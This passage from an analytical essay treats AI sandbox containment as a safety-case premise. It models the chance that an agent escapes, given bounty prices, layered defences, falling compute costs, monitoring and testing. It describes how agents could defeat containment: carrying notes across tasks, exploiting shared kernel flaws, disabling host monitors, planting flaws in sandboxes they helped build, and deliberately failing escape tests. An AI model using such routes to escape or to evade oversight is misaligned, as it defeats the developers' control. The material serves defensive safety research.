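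Traders with a finished exploit also have a reason to keep it secret here. At $8 each, a researcher could buy 1,000 contracts for $8,000 and receive $100,000 after demonstrating the escape, if the purchases didn't move the price. The researcher would want to buy slowly and might not reveal the flaw until just before the deadline, so it could go unfixed for months while the price implied an 8 per cent risk of escape. In a market with few traders, even a small purchase would raise the price sharply. The profit might then be less than an ordinary bounty, in which case the people who know most would stay away. An employee of the operator could also buy contracts and then plant a flaw.

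### A design for an AI laboratory's own sandbox

For an AI laboratory, a rising reward combined with paid searching looks like the best of these designs. As in the test proposed for cloud providers, the target would be a copy of the production system without real data, so researchers would be free to demonstrate a full takeover. The copy should also receive updates as late as the production system usually does, and the laboratory would pay for any working escape, including one that uses a published flaw.

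Paying specialists to search for an escape addresses the doubts about an unclaimed reward. Suppose the laboratory hires five specialists who work independently, and each would have a 50 per cent chance of escaping if the sandbox were cheap to break. If all five fail, the chance that the sandbox is cheap to break drops from 50 to 3 per cent. The failure of twenty unpaid researchers who all had the same better offer lowered that chance only to 33 per cent. The specialists should also have access to the laboratory's strongest model.

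The reward does not have to return to its lowest level after each escape. If the last escape cost $250,000, the laboratory could start the next round at $125,000 and raise the reward by 11 per cent a week, which would bring it back to the old price in about seven weeks. The maximum reward should be well above what Google and Pwn2Own pay for the same exploit. Sealed offers could work as an occasional check if enough specialists took part. Derivatives are a poor choice when mainly the laboratory's own staff know the sandbox's details, because they would be both the best-informed traders and the people most able to cause a break.

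None of these designs has a long price record for an agent sandbox. Vercel's challenge lasted two weeks, and React2Shell concerned a different kind of barrier. Google's kernel rewards go back to 2020, but Google has changed the amounts, the target and the conditions several times, so a payment from 2021 and one from 2026 aren't prices for the same thing. A useful price series would need constant rules while the software and the models change. Payers have good reasons to change the rules when the number of reports rises sharply, as Google did with its Chrome rewards.

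## Using a cost to break in a safety argument

In industries such as nuclear power, aviation and railways, the operator of a dangerous system often has to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. AI developers have begun to consider safety cases for their models. A cost to break could supply one premise, that a model can't get out of its sandbox, even if it tries, because getting out would cost far more than the model can spend.

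### Where the premise fits

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) set out a template for arguing that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They distinguish three reasons for believing that a model won't do something harmful: it couldn't do it even without safeguards (inability), it couldn't do it with the existing safeguards in place (control), or it could do it but wouldn't (trustworthiness). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) similarly describes inability as a model not being capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries to.

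An argument from containment is a control argument, because the sandbox is a safeguard. But it works like an inability argument, since it depends on what the model can't do and requires no assumptions about the model's goals.

The template uses two kinds of step to get from a broad claim to evidence. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, and substitution replaces a claim with a similar one that is easier to test. Each step needs a side-claim to justify it. A containment argument might run as follows.

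1. The model won't escape during this deployment.
2. It won't escape through the browser, the kernel, the container's settings, the hypervisor or the network. (Side-claim: there are no other routes.)
3. Getting through each of these costs far more than the model can spend. (Side-claim: the estimates are for an attacker at least as capable as the model, and for the same software and settings.)
4. The evidence for each estimate is a price, a record of effort or a test.

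Goemans and colleagues also ask developers to list "defeaters", the reasons why the evidence might not support a claim. One defeater for price evidence is that a completed sale gives only an upper bound on the cost to break, while step 3 needs a lower bound. The calculations below treat each price as the cost itself, so they probably make the layers look stronger than they are.

The template starts with the easiest ways to cause harm, because a model that can't manage those is unlikely to manage harder ones. Similarly, a boundary costs only as much to break as the cheapest route through it, so a developer should produce evidence about careless settings before evidence about the hypervisor.

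Goemans and colleagues chose not to express acceptable risk as a number because they thought tying test results to a numerical threshold would suggest "a level of calculability and rigour" that the field didn't have. A dollar figure could give the same false impression. However, showing that an argument fails takes much less precision than showing that it succeeds. For example, if a rough calculation puts the chance of a breach at 98 per cent, doubling the cost to break only lowers it to 86 per cent.

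### Money as a scale for attackers

Security analysts already use money to describe attackers. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report on protecting trained models from theft, sorts attacks into five tiers of operational capacity (OC). The definitions in the table are from a later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which reprints them.

| Tier | People | Time | Budget for the operation |
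|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | 1, with some limited professional expertise | several days | up to $1,000 |
| OC2, professional opportunists | 1, broadly capable | several weeks | up to $10,000 |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | 10 experienced professionals | several months | up to $1 million |
| OC4, leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from a variety of professions | a year | up to $10 million |
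| OC5, top priorities of the most capable states | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | years | up to $1 billion |

The higher tiers also have better infrastructure, and the top two can draw on state powers such as legal cover. Each tier has a matching security level, the protection needed to stop most attacks from that tier.

An attack that matched the budget in one row used to match the people and time in that row reasonably well too. A team of four working for six to nine months on a Chrome exploit chain would have fitted OC3 in every column. XBOW's chain in August 2026 cost about $40,000 in AI charges, which is an OC3 budget, but one researcher built it with AI agents in six days. A defender who assumes that attacks of a certain cost need a large team may therefore underestimate how many people can carry them out.

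A contained agent is also hard to place in the table. If it can use $100 of computing on each of 10,000 tasks, it has the $1 million budget of OC3 in total. RAND also puts insiders in that tier, because defending against them takes a comparable investment. Insiders have far fewer resources than a crime syndicate but much better access, and an agent working on a developer's own systems has some of that access.

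RAND advises caution in using the cost of an attack to measure security. It gives the example of a Chrome exploit estimated to cost $500,000 to buy or develop. The next attack costs much less for a state agency that already employs the researchers and owns the tools. Likewise, a model's developer has already paid for the training that made the model good at finding flaws, so the relevant cost is only the computing for one more exploit. XBOW's $40,000 and the $1,279 average in OpenAI's kernel run leave out most of the preparation, so they are better estimates of this cost, as long as the model doesn't need that preparation or already has its results.

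*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) instead uses money to measure what an AI agent could earn. It includes 25 real software systems with 40 flaws, for which organisations paid between $10 and $30,485 each. In the Detect task, an agent has to find a flaw and write an exploit that works on the vulnerable version but fails on a repaired one. In the Exploit task, the agent receives a description of the flaw first. A third task is to fix the flaw.

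The best agent at Detect, which used OpenAI's o3 model, succeeded on five flaws (12.5 per cent) within three attempts, with bounties totalling $3,720. When given a description of the flaw, the same agent exploited 47.5 per cent. Finding the flaw was evidently a large part of the difficulty for models of that generation, and publishing the flaw would have removed that part.

The dollar score is less informative than the success rates. The largest bounty in the set is worth eight times what the best agent earned, so one lucky find could greatly raise an agent's score. The amounts also reflect what each payer chose to offer, so they have all the problems of bounties as a measure of effort. The flaws were in open-source projects such as a platform for AI developers, so the results are weak evidence about kernels or hypervisors. The models tested are also from 2025.

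RAND's budgets describe how much money an attacker has, and *BountyBench* estimates how much an attacker could earn. A containment argument also needs estimates of how much the agent would have to spend to break out and how likely it is to succeed with less.

### The chance of a breach

Suppose the agent's search has no memory, so that each further dollar of computing has the same small chance of producing an escape, however much the agent has already spent. If the cost to break is *C* dollars, that chance is 1/*C* per dollar. The chance of finding nothing after spending *B* dollars is then (1 − 1/*C*)^*B*, which is very close to e^(−*B*/*C*). The chance of a breach is therefore

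1 − exp(−*B*/*C*).

The agent spends *C* on average before it succeeds, which fits the definition of cost to break as an expected cost. The table assumes the agent can spend $100 on computing for each task.

| Cost to break, *C* | Source of the figure | 1 task | 100 tasks | 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | Google's top reward for Chrome or KVM | 0.04% | 3.9% | 98% |
| $40,000 | XBOW's AI charges | 0.25% | 22% | almost 100% |
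| $1,280 | OpenAI's kernel average, rounded | 7.5% | over 99.9% | almost 100% |

The first row looks safe for a single task because the cost to break is 2,500 times the agent's budget. Over 10,000 tasks, however, the budgets total $1 million, or four times the cost to break, and an escape becomes very likely. RAND notes that, for human attackers too, the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts.

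It therefore isn't enough for the cost to break, *C*, to exceed what the agent can spend, because an agent that can spend half of *C* still gets out 39 per cent of the time. To keep the chance of a breach below 1 per cent, the agent's total spending has to stay below about 1 per cent of *C*. For 10,000 tasks at $100 each, *C* would have to be about $100 million, which is five times the highest offer on the three brokers' lists, Operation Zero's $20 million for a phone exploit. If *C* were $250,000, the agent could do only 25 tasks before the chance passed 1 per cent.

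### What the formula assumes

The table's figures are for an agent that tries to escape on every task and spends its whole budget on trying. If it tried on only one task in a hundred, the chance of an escape over 10,000 tasks at *C* = $250,000 would fall from 98 to 3.9 per cent. A developer may have good reason to believe that the model seldom tries, but that is a belief about the model's intentions. A developer who relies on it is making partly a trustworthiness argument, and can't claim that the argument holds "even if the model tries to get out".

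Real searches also have memory, which can make the formula wrong in either direction. An exploit may need a minimum amount of continuous work. If that minimum is $1,000 of computing, an agent that starts afresh on every $100 task will never succeed, and the formula overstates the risk. If the agent can leave notes for itself in a file or a shared code repository, it can continue one search across many tasks, and the $100 limit no longer prevents it from building the exploit.

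SandboxEscapeBench suggests that a developer who estimates *C* from long, expensive searches could greatly underestimate the risk of escape in short tasks. Marchand and colleagues found that success rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount spent, so the first dollars added the most. In the earlier invented example, a $1 attempt succeeds 10 per cent of the time and a $10 attempt 20 per cent. Fitting the formula to the $10 attempts gives a *C* of about $45, which predicts that a $1 attempt will succeed only 2.2 per cent of the time instead of 10.

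Marchand and colleagues stress that this pattern comes from pooling many different weaknesses and needn't hold for each one. Some weaknesses can be exploited almost at once, while others take a long time. A developer who doesn't know which kind is present faces a similar problem with *C*, the cost to break. Suppose *C* is equally likely to be $1,280 or $250,000. The chance of a breach on one task is then either 7.5 or 0.04 per cent, and the correct estimate is the average of the two, 3.8 per cent. Calculating the chance from the average cost, about $125,600, gives only 0.08 per cent, which is too low by a factor of almost 50. Nearly all the risk comes from the possibility that the boundary is cheap to break, so ruling that out matters more than refining the cost estimate for a strong boundary.

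Finally, the formula holds *C* constant, but in practice *C* rises when the operator installs a fix and can fall to almost zero on the day somebody publishes a flaw that the machine still has.

### How layers combine

If an agent has to break through several layers one after another, the expected costs add up. If a container costs $1,280 to break and the virtual machine around it costs $250,000, breaking both costs $251,280. By this measure, the container adds only half a per cent to the total for the virtual machine alone.

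The container can do much more than that if the operator wipes the machine after each task. The agent then has to find both exploits within the same $100. When *B* is small compared with both costs, the chance of this is approximately

*B*² / (2*C*₁*C*₂),

where *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the costs of the two layers. The table applies the same reasoning to other arrangements. All of them assume that the agent carries nothing over from one task to the next.

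| Arrangement | Sum of the layers' costs | 1 task | 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer at $250,000 | $250,000 | 0.04% | 98% |
| One layer at $1,280 inside one at $250,000 | $251,280 | 0.0015% | 14% |
| Four independent layers at $1,280 each | $5,120 | 0.00015% | 1.4% |
| The same four layers, with a shared flaw that costs $250,000 to find and exploit | $5,120 | 0.04% | 98% |

Four cheap layers do far better than one expensive layer in this setting, but only because the agent has to start again. An attacker who can keep working would need only about a fiftieth as much money to get through the four layers as to get through the expensive one. If the agent can save its progress, $1 million would pay for all four exploits almost 200 times over, and an escape is practically certain. A developer who relies on several layers therefore has to control what the agent can store between tasks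 as carefully as the layers themselves.

The last row shows how much the result depends on the layers being independent. One flaw that gets through all four layers brings the chance back to 98 per cent, the same as for the single $250,000 layer. Such flaws are quite plausible. Nested containers rely on the same kernel. KVM is part of the host's kernel, so putting a virtual machine around a container doesn't necessarily remove the dependence on Linux. Strengthening Firecracker or KVM would not have prevented PwnEscape, for example. Monitoring software can have the same weakness, because an agent that takes over the host's kernel may be able to switch off a monitor running on that host.

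RAND asks for two independent security layers at its third level, four at the fourth and eight at the fifth, because it expects well-funded attackers to have several exploits ready. It also treats distinct kinds of attack as separate paths, so extra protection on one path doesn't make up for a gap in another. For example, an agent can escape through a network connection left open, no matter how many hypervisors contain it.

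### How quickly an estimate goes out of date

Somebody has to keep a safety case correct from the start of a system's development until the operator retires the system. Goemans and colleagues want developers to attach a written procedure for revising the argument when circumstances change. For a cost to break, an important part of that procedure is deciding how long an estimate remains usable.

One possible rate of decline comes from the research group Epoch AI. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates a slower decline of five- to tenfold a year. At these rates, a cost to break of $250,000 would change as follows.

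| Yearly decline | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | $112,000 | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| 10-fold | $79,000 | $25,000 | $2,500 |
| 13-fold | $69,000 | $19,000 | $1,500 |

At Epoch's rate, the chance of a breach on a single $100 task would rise from 0.04 to 0.52 per cent in a year.

There are good reasons to take this rate seriously. Epoch looked for the cheapest way to reach a fixed score at different dates, and cost to break is defined similarly, as the lowest cost of a fixed result. The few figures from security suggest a decline at least as fast. For example, the cost of finding one particular Chrome flaw in Xint's tests fell tenfold between July and September 2026. Also, a developer who assumes too fast a decline will retest too early, which is much less harmful than retesting too late.

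But Epoch's five benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games of skill, and none of them measures hacking. Software makers also fix flaws and add defences, whereas exam questions stay the same, so a boundary that improves quickly enough could become more expensive to break even as AI gets cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues included software engineering, which is closer to writing exploits, and that may be a reason to prefer their lower range.

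The average also hides large differences. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the example of a 75 per cent score on a PhD-level science exam. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could reach that score for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched it for 0.04 cents a question, so the price had fallen 750-fold, or more than 80-fold a year.

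A bigger problem is that AI abilities sometimes improve suddenly. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 try several hundred times to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits, and it succeeded twice. When the experiment was repeated with Claude Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. If both models had the same number of attempts at the same price, the cost per exploit fell about 90-fold, a drop that would take 21 months at Epoch's rate. A developer who had fitted a smooth curve to the older model's results would have had no warning of this drop.

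The rate is therefore more useful for setting an expiry date than for predicting a cost. Suppose an estimate puts the cost to break at $250,000 and the safety argument requires at least $100,000. The estimate expires after about four months if costs fall 13-fold a year and after about seven months if they fall fivefold. A new model should invalidate the estimate immediately. If the developer keeps the same model with the same limit on tokens, cheaper AI elsewhere matters much less. The main danger is then that somebody else, perhaps with a better model, publishes a flaw before the operator has installed the fix.

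### Computing time, inside knowledge and detection

A sandboxed model has computing time and a number of attempts but no money, which could be an objection to using dollar figures. This is hardly a problem for figures such as XBOW's and OpenAI's, which are computing time at the prices that customers pay. A budget of $100 a task means as much computing as $100 buys, so a developer could replace the dollars with tokens on both sides of the comparison. The objection is much stronger against bounties and broker prices. Nobody can convert Google's $250,000 reward into tokens, because Google didn't derive it from an amount of work.

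Even the AI figures may not carry over exactly. OpenAI's agents could test candidate flaws in separate sandboxes, and XBOW ran several searches in parallel. A contained agent may have only the machine it is trying to break, and a failed attempt can crash that machine. This would make an escape more expensive than the published averages. However, an agent might also obtain more computing than its developer intended, for example by starting further agents or using time meant for its assigned work. The limit on *B* is therefore reliable only if the system that enforces it is outside the agent's reach.

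The model may also know more about the boundary than an outside attacker would. A company that uses a model to maintain its own infrastructure may have shown it the sandbox's code and settings. RAND's third security level assumes attackers with this kind of knowledge, either because they are insiders or because they have studied a system for longer than its developers have. *BountyBench* found that the same agent did almost four times as well when it was given a description of the flaw. A model that helped write the sandbox could even have left a flaw there on purpose, in which case the cost to break would be close to zero for that model and high for everyone else. A developer should therefore estimate *C* for an attacker who has the code, and use a sandbox that the contained model did not help build.

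Detection works in the developer's favour, since an operator who notices an escape attempt can stop the search. Let *D* be the average amount that an agent spends on searching before somebody notices and shuts it down for good. If detection is also equally likely at every point in the search, the chance that the agent escapes first is

*D* / (*C* + *D*),

no matter how many tasks the developer planned to run. With *D* at $10,000, this comes to 3.8 per cent when *C* is $250,000, 20 per cent when it is $40,000 and 89 per cent when it is $1,280. In the first case, monitoring reduces the chance over a long deployment from 98 to under 4 per cent. To get the same result from the sandbox alone, the developer would have to make it about 100 times as expensive to break.

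The calculation assumes that the operator ends the deployment, or at least closes the route, after the first detection. It also assumes that the agent does something detectable before it succeeds. SandboxEscapeBench gives mildly encouraging evidence for the second assumption: when an agent crashed its sandbox, it did so at a median of 11 per cent of the way through the attempt. But those agents had no reason to avoid detection. A careful agent could read the code it has access to and plan its exploit at length before doing anything unusual, and *D* would then be much larger than these attempts suggest.

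### Testing with a model at least as capable

A developer can avoid relying on exploit prices by running the test proposed earlier for cloud providers, in which a model tries to escape from a copy of the production system. If every attempt fails, the money spent on testing supports a lower bound on *C*.

Establishing the lower bound is expensive, however, because the bound is only a third of the money spent on testing. To keep the chance of a breach below 1 per cent, *C* also has to be about 100 times what the deployed model could spend. The developer would therefore have to spend 300 times the deployed model's budget on failed escape attempts, or $300 million if the model could spend $100 on each of 10,000 tasks. A test as large as OpenAI's $1.2 million run against the Linux kernel would cover about 40 such tasks, even if it produced no escapes.

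Monitoring reduces the required testing to a manageable amount. If detection ends the search after $10,000 on average, *C* needs to be only $990,000 to keep the chance at 1 per cent, and about $3 million of failed tests would support that value. The developer would also have to test the monitoring, because the whole saving depends on it.

A more capable tester reduces the cost further. If the testing model can find an escape with a tenth of the computing the deployed model would need, each dollar spent on testing is equivalent to ten dollars of computing for the deployed model. A laboratory about to deploy its strongest model has no more capable model to test with, but it can give the model advantages during the test that it won't have in use, such as the sandbox's source code, a copy of the host to experiment on and help from human experts.

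The test also has to resemble the real attack closely enough to stand in for it. In Goemans and colleagues' terms, this is the side-claim that supports the substitution. Marchand and colleagues used fairly simple agents, without web search or memory between attempts, and think more elaborate agents might do better. They also left out attacks on the hardware and attempts to persuade the people running the test. They warn that a lack of successes at one budget doesn't show that no flaw exists. None of the models in their first round solved either level-4 scenario, but Mythos Preview, with 40 times as many tokens, solved both.

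Another problem arises when the tester is the model that the developer wants to contain. The argument is supposed to hold even if that model is trying to escape, which would give it a reason to fail the test on purpose. Running the model against a copy of the boundary with a known flaw, as suggested for cloud providers, would expose a model that is weak or gives up easily, but it might not expose one that exploits the known flaw and conceals a new one.

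Outside researchers competing for a reward don't depend on that model's cooperation, so payments to them are still a useful check on the developer's tests. If the tests put the cost of an escape at $400,000 or more and a researcher then collects $50,000 for one, the developer should assume the tests missed something, unless publicity or earlier work explains the gap.
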